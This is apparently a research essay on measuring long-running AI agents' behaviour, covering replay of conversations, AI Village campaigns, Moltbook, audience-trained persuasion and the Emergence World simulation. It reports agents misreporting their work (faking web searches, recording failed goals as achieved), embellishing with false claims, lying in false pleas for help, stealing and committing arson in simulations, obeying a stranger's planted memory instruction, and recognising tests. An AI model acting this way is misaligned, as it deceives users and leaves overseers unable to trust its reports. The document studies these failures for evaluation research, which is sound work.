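The top row also shows how much the question affects the result. The fresh copy recognised nearly every reward-hacking test when asked, but the copy doing the work mentioned an alignment test in barely one run in a hundred. Many of the real conversations wrongly classified as tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

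Replaying conversations also restores much of the variety that a handwritten scenario lacks. Contexts appear in the sample about as often as they did in use, so the sample's rate of misbehaviour can serve directly as a forecast. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in only 7.

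A replay can look real and still give a wrong forecast. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which mattered more than changes in what users asked.

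Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. This model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to the network. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model worked without those aids, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

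Even a perfect imitation ends with the model's reply or its final action. The original user never reads the new answer, and nobody complains, pays or writes back the next day. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several further exchanges, but their forecasts concern ordinary chats, most of which don't build on weeks of earlier contact. If a new model took over one of the Village's letters to a charity and invented a partner, a grader would catch the lie, but no charity would receive the letter, and the agent would have no reply to misread in its notes. A seeded history can supply the weeks before the letter but not the charity's response. OpenAI keeps its unreleased models away from live systems because a model that can act on them could leak data or do damage during the test meant to predict such harm.

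## Audience feedback

Unlike a letter to a charity, which has one intended reader, a tweet, newsletter or game has an audience that the agent does not choose and mostly cannot see. The agent learns about its audience only from the few people who reply, donate, follow or mock. Their responses reach its later sessions through its notes and, as Kozobarich explains, through the recent chat in its prompt. If an agent notes that jokes get replies, it will probably write more jokes in its next session, and it may add the replies to those to its notes too.

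### Two fundraisers a year apart

AI Digest ran two charity campaigns, raising $1,984 in 2025 with viewers in the chat and $510 in 2026 without them. Together, the campaigns look like a test of an audience's effect.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised per hour of running time | About $30 (66 hours) | About $5.50 (93 hours) |
| Agents | Four early models, three of them replaced during the run | A similarly small group of newer models, with two added near the end |
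| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Médecins Sans Frontières |
| Main promotion | Twitter and direct outreach | Posts on sites for AI agents |
| Writing to strangers | Agents sent out a press release | Staff approval required |

Tekofsky blames the drop mainly on weaker interest among viewers, who had given most of the money in 2025. Viewers also helped and distracted the agents that year. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a person had to tell it that debugging would not get the message delivered. Other visitors wasted the agents' time by asking for an arcade game, cat videos or maths lessons in Spanish. Closing the chat therefore removed donors, helpers and distractions at once, and it is impossible to tell from the total raised how much each mattered. If viewers mattered only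 as donors, the drop is not evidence of how an audience changes an agent's conduct.

Other things had also changed by 2026. The agents had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which rarely donate. Staff introduced the approval step for unsolicited messages partway through, and a bug lost the first day's requests. Until 14 April the agents also believed the record to beat was $232, a figure from one agent's page. gemini-3-1-pro published the correction in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, when the campaign had raised $320 from 12 donors.

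The higher target made little visible difference. The agents had raised $300 in the first 12 days, about $25 a day, and raised $210 in the last ten, about $21 a day. But only 17 people donated during the campaign, and three more gifts of $500 would have closed the gap with 2025. A better controlled test would run two groups of the same models at the same time, open the chat to viewers in only one, and compare what the agents publish as well as what they raise.

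The 2026 campaign provides better evidence of the feedback loop. According to AI Digest's summary, which a language model wrote, GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not make a YouTube channel, but made one after a supporter called Minuteandone told it that it could. The same person reported cut-off links, suggested a game, and objected that a page generating thank-you letters "feels kinda like your lying". The agents changed their work each time, although the campaign's chat was closed to outsiders.

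An audience of other agents can generate a lot of activity but little information. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Tekofsky counted 187,460 comments, all but 190 of them written by Claude Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on such sites were repeating themselves and sensibly listed the threads to avoid. When it later condensed its notes, it turned this into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

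### One comment and two essays

In November 2025, when each agent had to start a Substack newsletter, a reader calling themselves Anomie sent Claude Opus 4.5 a private message. Anomie quoted two lines of Yeats and said it was vital to remember them, but didn't explain why. Opus gave the lines a section marked "CRITICAL" in its memory file.

Another reader saw this and asked, in a comment on Opus's newsletter, whether Opus was too gullible for long tasks among people whose remarks it might take as instructions, and suggested that it write a post about this. Opus replied. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had confused itself with Opus, searched its own newsletter for the comment and announced in the chat that it didn't exist. Opus misread the Substack page as confirmation that it had imagined its reply, so it replied again and published "The Gullibility Problem", which repeated the mistake. A third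 reader pointed out that both replies were there. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had also taken the comment as addressed to itself and written an essay about it.

A laboratory could reproduce the first step with one scripted message. It could also vary the sender, since remembering a request is more reasonable when it comes from the person in charge than from a stranger. Reproducing the later steps would take several agents with similar names, a shared chat and a confusing web page, because the reader's comment only triggered errors that the agents then passed to each other.

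### Few followers and few players

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) covers a goal that ran from July to November 2026, in which each agent had its own target to maximise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was Twitter followers. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which also includes a machine-written history, reports that the agent reached about 145 followers in a retro-gaming niche before its account was suspended. In October the staff changed its target to followers on delve.town, where it had 63 by early November.

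GPT-5.5 had to attract daily users. It made a free puzzle and published more than 300 versions, but AI Digest reports that its audience mostly stayed in single digits, and some of the recorded visits were its own tests. Numbers that small are nearly useless for deciding what to change. Suppose that one version draws five players a day on average and a better one would draw six. If daily counts vary as independent random arrivals do, the number of days each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

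$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(5+6)}{(6-5)^2} \approx 86$$

Testing the two versions one after the other would take 172 days, longer than the goal lasted. An agent in this position can learn from a reader who explains what is wrong, but it cannot use its visitor counts to determine which of 300 versions was best.

Gemini responded to weak audience feedback by repeating itself. In October it sent near-identical messages to a dozen game developers. On 3 November the staff told it that its Twitter posts had become repetitive and asked it to stop posting and contacting people. It agreed, then spent the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis called "Architecture of Friction". Its memory file listed the follower goal as "successfully achieved".

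Researchers could easily simulate silence in a laboratory and check within hours whether an agent starts repeating itself when nobody answers. It is harder to know whether an agent that copes well with an afternoon of silence would still cope well after three months, when its notes describe one failed campaign after another.

### What observers hear about

People who watch agents also decide which episodes everyone else hears about. Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and within days people were sharing screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness, denouncing humanity and founding a religion based on crustaceans. Small Wars Journal's *Moltbook and the Rise of Networked AI Agents* (2026) recommended videos in which agents "generate unsettling themes without explicit human direction".

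Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts from the forum's first days. If people were 100 times as likely to share such a post as any other (an invented figure), these posts would make up about 30% of what outsiders saw. Researchers who use widely shared examples to choose which behaviours to reproduce may therefore pick very rare ones, and they need the full logs to find out how rare.

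Some of the famous posts may not have been the agents' own idea, or even written by agents. A security flaw let people post as any agent. Li also cites an investigation that found several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

### Separating agents from their owners

Li tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, but their owners can prompt them at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were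 classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li could not trace any of six viral themes to an agent with clearly regular timing.

The method can err in both directions. An agent that published 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap when its computer was off, would have a coefficient of about 1.5 and count as human-influenced although nobody prompted it. Regular timing also does not show that the ideas are the agent's own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to preach a new religion and then leave it alone, and its posts would appear on schedule.

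Li relies mainly on a shutdown to validate the classification. After a security breach took the site offline, every agent had to log in again, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that attentive owners reconnected their agents first. But Li contradicts that idea elsewhere, attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents that needed no reconfiguring and came back before the owners did.

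The viral themes also became rarer after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that they had depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions to agents, declined even more. It became 3.9 times rarer, compared with 2.5 times for talk of consciousness and 2.9 times for the crustacean religion. A passing fad would produce much the same decline. Li acknowledges that there was no set of posts with known origins on which to test the method. The study gives good reason to doubt that a viral post shows what agents do unprompted, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as field rates.

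The forum's comments were also a poor guide for the agents. Four accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on a single day, so an agent that treated comments as approval would have been adapting to a spam script.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed Moltbook for almost five months and asked how owners shape what their agents write. They represented the meaning of each post as a vector of length 1 and measured the variety of an agent's posts in a week by

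$$D = 1-\frac{nR^2-1}{n-1}$$

where *n* is the number of posts and *R* the length of their average vector. If all the posts are identical, *R* is 1 and *D* is 0. If they have nothing in common, *D* is 1. Across 30,076 regularly active agents, variety declined over the weeks and different agents' posts became slightly more alike.

Some agents resisted this narrowing. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. They conclude that the owners of more varied agents valued novelty, supplied broader material and changed it when the output grew repetitive. Owners of less varied agents also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. How often owners stepped in did not distinguish the two groups. These are associations, and owners who care about novelty may differ in other ways, such as how much time they have. Still, they suggest that an agent's owner, who can rewrite its instructions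 after reading its posts, may be the most influential member of its audience. A short episode that starts with a fresh agent and no owner would miss both the narrowing and the owner's correction of it.

### Training on a simulated audience

The main laboratory study of audience pressure used no real readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the versions and chose one.

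El and Zou used these choices to train the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each simulated person thought of the two versions. The table shows the results of text feedback on items the models had not seen in training. GPT-4o judged whether each text contained false claims.

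| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

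The false claims were typically small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The abstract makes the effect sound larger than it is. Its "7.5% engagement boost" with "188.6% more disinformation" means that Qwen won 57.5% of contests while posts with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% gain and raised deception by 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

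It is also unclear how much of the rise the audience caused. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, although the simulated customers hardly preferred them, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training a model on its own writing might add some false claims whichever version the audience picks. Researchers could test this by training another copy on versions chosen at random.

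El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers' preference therefore held for real readers in that case. But the participants only chose between descriptions. They never received a watch case, so they couldn't find out what it was made of.

This kind of learning differs from learning in the Village, where agents adapt only through their notes. A habit learned in training affects every copy of the model and remains when someone clears an agent's notes. Training also takes many examples, here about a thousand items per task, whereas one message from Anomie was enough to change Opus's notes. In the formula for field rates, notes change how often an agent is in a given state, while training changes what it does in that state. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence about what developers might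 cause by training models on clicks and sales. It does not show that an agent with fixed weights would start to exaggerate because its exaggerated posts had done well.

### What real readers would have to confirm

A laboratory could use simulated readers to test whether audience preferences change what agents write. The agents would publish, read the replies, update their notes and publish again over many sessions. Researchers could make the readers favour vivid posts and check whether the agents begin to embellish. A second group of agents should receive the same replies shuffled among their posts, so that the amount of praise stays the same but no longer depends on what each agent wrote. If both groups drift in the same direction, the readers' preferences are not the cause.

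Simulated readers are less reliable as a guide to what people like. Twenty personalities played by one model share its tastes. If the correlation between any two of their votes is ρ, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{20}{1+19\rho}$$

independent readers, which is only about two if ρ is 0.5. More personalities would barely help, while a few hundred real readers could show whether the preference is genuine, as they did for the sales pitches.

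Real readers may also punish dishonesty in ways that a simulated audience cannot. Minuteandone complained about the thank-you letters. In August 2026, a correspondent named Muninn Alder told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had answered only because it had volunteered that it was an AI. Researchers can write such reactions into a simulation, but only field data can show how common they are. The same is true of organised mischief. According to AI Digest, the agents in the 2025 merchandise contest fell for an elaborate campaign by viewers about surging "squirrel stocks".

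Platforms also respond to agents, sometimes by shutting them out. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot during the first fundraiser, before it had earned enough standing to post about the charity, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its Twitter account while it was still gaining followers. In a simulation without moderators, an agent could keep spamming long after a real site would have blocked it.

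## Rebuilding the missing features in the laboratory

A researcher can write moderators into a simulated forum only after realising that they matter, whereas a field run includes them whether or not anyone has thought of them. Researchers can add missing features to a short episode by giving it a history, speeding up its clock or letting it run for weeks. They can also remove a single feature from a full field run and see what changes.

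### Giving an episode a past

Researchers who seed an episode from a field run have to copy more than the agent's memory file. According to Kozobarich, a Village agent starts each session with a prompt that also contains its current goal, recent chat and some of its recent computer history. The memory file also refers to documents and accounts. If a link in it leads nowhere, the agent may reasonably conclude that something is broken, which would spoil a study of agents that see faults where there are none.

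Seeding laboratory episodes with saved notes could show why o3 spent a week looking for a spreadsheet instead of playing games. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith writes that o3 had added the games goal to its memory without removing old to-do items about the spreadsheet, so it still treated them as active. When the staff reminded it of the goal, it played for one session and went back to searching. But Binksmith also thinks o3 has a preference for spreadsheets. To test the two explanations, researchers could start copies of o3 from that week's notes and delete the old items from half of them. The old items would be the cause if only the copies that kept them went searching, but if the other copies opened a spreadsheet anyway, the model's preference would be enough to explain the behavior.

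The history can come from three places.

| Source of the history | Advantage | Weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a real run | Has the errors and gaps that weeks of rewriting produce | Follows one agent's path; may contain private data | Collecting and cleaning field records |
| Written by researchers | One sentence can vary while the rest stays fixed | Contains only causes that the researchers thought of; may look too tidy | A few hours of writing |
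| Generated by the tested model | Matches the model's own style and judgement | Reaches only the states that the preparatory run happens to reach | Time and tokens for that run |

A note written by researchers is probably enough to test how a model acts on a particular claim, since Das and colleagues found that planted notes worked about as well as self-written ones over a single step. Testing whether the model would write such a note itself requires letting it generate its own history, possibly many times if the state is rare. Copied notes are the best choice for explaining a particular field incident, provided the same model reads them, because the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found depended heavily on which model took over the history.

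Once a history exists, running each further episode takes few additional resources. But after a developer retires a model such as o3, researchers can no longer give that model its own notes. They also still have to simulate any replies from the people mentioned in the notes.

### Speeding up the clock

A simulation with its own clock can move the date forward whenever the agent acts, as Vending-Bench does. Deliveries then arrive, debts fall due and old notes go out of date within hours of real time. Project Sid, an earlier simulation of agent societies in Minecraft, fitted 12 game days into four hours, according to *Emergence World*.

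Skipping time when nothing happens reduces realism very little, because a model does no processing between calls. The AI Village's agents are active for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a simulation that skipped the other 128 would run about four times as fast with the same number of actions.

To go faster than that, the simulation has to give the agent fewer actions per simulated day, so its memory changes less. Suppose a Village agent acts every ten seconds and updates its notes once every 40 actions. In an eight-hour day, it takes 2,880 actions and updates its notes 72 times. A simulated agent with the same note-taking rule but only 20 actions a day would make about 180 updates in a simulated year, as many as the Village agent makes in two and a half days. The action rates are invented, but they show how a simulated year may contain too few updates for an agent to start treating a guess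 as a fact. Researchers should therefore report the number of actions and memory updates along with the simulated time.

A fast clock also works badly if the world moves while the agent is thinking. In the Village's games week, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at Tetris immediately because the blocks had moved by the time it acted. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a survival game for testing agents, in which programs written by the agents keep running between calls to the model. If researchers doubled the speed of such a world without speeding up the model, the task would become harder because each decision would have to cover twice as many events. Researchers also cannot speed up real customers or live news.

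The method saves calendar time but not necessarily money, since the main expense depends on the number of model calls and the length of each prompt.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

When a controlled world runs for weeks, researchers don't have to guess which history matters, because the agents produce it themselves. The company Emergence AI took this approach in *Emergence World*, which ran five parallel towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same map, rules, roles, starting resources, tools, and weather and news schedules. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

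Each agent had a role, such as conflict mediator, and kept a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if the energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their recent work for the others to vote on. They could also propose laws, including laws to create or remove agents, which needed 70% support. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had working tools for punching, stealing and setting fires.

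| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of all, close to deadlock |
| Grok | 0; all died in about four days | 183 | Few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0; all died within seven days | 2 | No votes |

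The crime totals come from the company's own post on *Emergence World*. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352. The paper also attributes 28 fires to an agent named Flora in one place and 56 in another. The exact counts are therefore not very reliable, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference between 0 and 683.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive, so low crime was not always a sign of success. The paper interprets the Claude agents' 98% approval rate as automatic agreement, but part of it may come from the voting rule. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, and a proposal passes as soon as six others agree. If voting then closes, up to three opponents never get to vote. The Claude world's average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

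The Claude world's clean record also covers only punches, thefts and fires. To find lies, the researchers had a language model search the logs and checked its findings against records such as the credit ledger. In the Claude world they confirmed 18 false pleas for help, in which agents claimed to have no credits left while holding some. This was more than in any other world, but one plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. The Claude agents also lived much longer than the Grok agents, and the daily rates were similar, with 18 cases in 15 days for Claude and four in about four days for Grok.

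*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presents the results as something of a ranking, although the paper makes no statistical claims about how the models compare. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model, while the other three are fast or small versions, and Grok ran without reasoning. The difference between Claude and the others may therefore reflect capability as much as attitudes to crime.

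The prompts also encouraged some of the crime. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", then added that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool recommended it only for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", so a model that used it may have been role-playing. All the models read the same text, so the differences between them are still informative, but the crime rates are a poor estimate of what the models would do to real property.

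### Different conduct in the mixed world

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with others. The table gives the share of their actions that broke the rules, not counting lies.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

*Emergence World* attributes this to "normative drift", in which agents adjust to the standards of those around them. Grok's rate fell the most, but the comparison is not quite fair because Grok played all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed world. For example, the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommend "physical confrontations", took part in the first fight in the Grok world but ran on Gemini in the mixed one. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would remove this problem.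 The model clearly matters as well, since the risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions on Grok and 0.07% on Claude in the mixed world.

The evidence that Claude changed comes from a single incident. On the tenth day, the risk researcher, an agent named Kade, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Nobody in the Claude world had set any fires, so Kade may have been retaliating against an unusual provocation rather than gradually changing its standards. To test this, researchers could run a seeded episode that puts fresh copies of Claude in front of Flora just after the second fire, some with Kade's memories of the previous ten days and some with only a short account of the fires. If both groups stole equally often, the provocation would be enough to explain the thefts.

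The mixed world's crime count levelled off after 8 April. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached a limit or that the agents had learned restraint. A simpler possible reason, mentioned in the company's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

### How much the first week predicted

The paper reports that the worlds diverged within the first week. Its daily figures suggest the main differences were visible even sooner. A language model produced these figures by flagging possible violations, including attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so they are higher than the crime totals but still useful for timing.

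| World | Flagged by the end of 29 March | By 4 April | By 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 51 | 414, with all agents dead | – |
| Gemini | 14 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 5 | 127 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 23 | – |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The three most violent worlds ranked in the same order on the first day as they did by their later daily rates. The Grok world had punches, threats and a theft in its first 90 minutes. The Claude agents passed twelve laws within a day. If new runs showed the same pattern, laboratories could run many worlds for a day or two and save the long runs for cases that were still unclear. This would weaken the paper's conclusion that short tests cannot measure long-horizon behaviour.

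Short runs would still predict totals poorly. Projecting Gemini's average rate up to 4 April forward to 14 April gives about 605 flagged acts, 40% below the actual figure. The same method predicts none for Claude, because the first deception in the Claude world came on 7 April, the tenth date in the log. A one-week test would have missed all 29 flagged cases. Eleven of these came from experiments in which the agents deliberately spread false claims, but the other 18 were the false pleas.

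The researchers also noticed the early divergence after the runs had finished. A fairer test would have them forecast the outcome on the second day of several new runs and compare each forecast with what happened. They ran each of the five configurations "several times" and found the general outcome consistent, but the paper plots one representative run per world and doesn't report how much the others varied.

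The paper is inconsistent about how long the agents ran, referring to 15 "real-time days" in one place and 15 days of "simulated time" in another. Real time is more likely, because the daily figures cover 17 calendar dates and the prompts gave the time and weather in New York. If so, the method is as slow as a field run. It also takes a lot of compute. The five worlds produced 70,489 logged actions. If each action required a separate prompt of 20,000 tokens, an invented but reasonable size, the total would be 1.4 billion tokens, about as many as 56 runs of Vending-Bench use.

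For this money and time, researchers get agents whose memories they wrote themselves and whose neighbours remember them. For example, after the town hall had marked the creation of a new resident called Lux as done, the mixed world's last three agents spent days preparing to welcome it, and their preparations included a published letter. Lux never appeared. A researcher writing a seed would be unlikely to think of such a situation. But the world still has no outside customers, real money or human readers, and its designers decide what can happen in it.

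Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict describes it as a builder of AI agents and orchestration systems for businesses, and the company's post concludes that autonomous agents need formally verified safeguards. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the results, but not to dismiss them, especially as the company has released prompts and logs that others can check.

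### Taking one feature away from a field run

When researchers remove one feature from a field run, everything else stays in place, including influences that nobody has noticed. Ideally, they would give two groups of the same models the same goal on the same days and remove the feature from only one group. AI Digest has tried simpler versions of this comparison in the Village.

It first ran the games goal with a shared chat in August 2025. Seven agents had three hours a day for five days and, by Binksmith's count, won no games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper, then followed Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048, where its best score was slightly higher than Opus's. When the goal was repeated without shared information, the agents all stayed with their first games.

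This suggests the chat helped agents find better games, but it was not the only influence. GPT-5 could read the chat, yet it chose Minesweeper within a minute and never switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games, mostly because it mistook its own errors for bugs and moved on. Tekofsky does not report how many times AI Digest repeated the goal or whether the agents kept their old notes, so some of the difference may be chance.

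Such a comparison is also hard to score accurately. The machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) names Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing a tile-matching game, but Binksmith found that the model had never matched a pair. Agents may exaggerate more when others can read their announcements, so researchers who rely on the agents' own reports could mistake a change in exaggeration for a change in skill.

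AI Digest has also given single agents goals designed for the whole Village. Tekofsky reports that a single agent was typically about as effective as the group. This is a good reason to use one agent if only the finished work matters, but it is much weaker evidence about conduct, because a group's help and interference could cancel out in the final result while producing very different behaviour along the way.

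A laboratory can make this kind of comparison more precisely. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and varied only the model's capability and how the agents coordinated. Without a fixed budget, a group of eleven agents would use far more computing power than one agent.

Removal, too, can miss some of a feature's effects, because an agent's notes may still contain traces of the feature. An agent that has relied on a group chat for months may behave differently without it than one that never had it. Removal also takes the most resources of any method if researchers want a reliable rate. Suppose half of all week-long runs with a chat produce a certain false claim, compared with 10% of runs without one. To detect this difference 80% of the time, researchers would need about 17 runs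 of each kind. At 40 hours per run, that means running agent groups for 1,360 hours, with real strangers receiving the false claims.

### An illustrative design for one belief

For example, the following design combines seeding and removal to find out why an agent like Gemini 2.5 Pro believes that its computer is under attack.

Each episode gives a new copy of the model two hours to list ten products in a test web shop. It starts with one of three sets of notes:

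- fresh notes, which contain only the goal
- the real notes that Gemini had in mid-June 2026
- the real notes with the belief deleted, including any names for the supposed attacker, but with the record of failed clicks left in

The shop works properly in half of the episodes with each set. In the other half, it ignores one click in five at random. The software logs where every click lands, so researchers can tell the agent's misses from real faults. They count the episodes in which the agent blames deliberate interference for a failure.

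The table lists the clearest possible patterns. In each cell, the first word applies to the working shop and the second to the faulty one.

| Fresh notes | Real notes | Belief deleted | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | High, high | Low, low | The written belief sustains itself, even without faults |
| Low, low | Low, high | Low, low | The belief needs real faults to feed on, so repairing either the notes or the shop would stop it |
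| Low, low | High, high | High, high | Something else in the notes, such as their tone or the list of failures, is enough to bring the belief back |
| Low, high | Low, high | Low, high | The faults cause the belief, and a short episode without a history can reproduce it |
| High, high | High, high | High, high | The model tends to form the belief by itself, perhaps after its own misclicks |
| Low, low | Low, low | Low, low | The episode lacks something the Village had, or the model has recognised the test |

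Real results would be less tidy, so researchers would also measure how much more the faults matter when the agent has its real notes:

$$I = (R_{\text{faulty}} - R_{\text{working}}) - (F_{\text{faulty}} - F_{\text{working}})$$

Here *R* is the rate of blaming an attacker with the real notes, and *F* is the rate with fresh notes. If the rates were 70% and 20% with the real notes, and 10% and 0% with fresh ones, *I* would be 40 percentage points. With rates in this range, running 40 episodes per condition, or 240 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 30 points.

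The condition with the belief deleted also helps control for evaluation awareness. Real notes may make the episode more convincing than fresh ones would, and this alone could change how the agent behaves. Notes with only the belief removed should look almost as real. Researchers could replace the deleted sentences with neutral text to keep the length equal.

All the episodes with real notes would still come from one agent's history, so the result might not apply to another agent that had developed the same belief. Researchers would need notes from other agents or dates to find out. Two hours may also be too short to show whether deleting the belief has a lasting effect. Binksmith says the staff once told Gemini to assume operator error by default. Its performance improved while this instruction was at the top of its memory, but repeated rewriting eventually removed it. A deleted belief could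 return gradually too, so some copies should continue for many more sessions while researchers check whether an attacker reappears in their notes.
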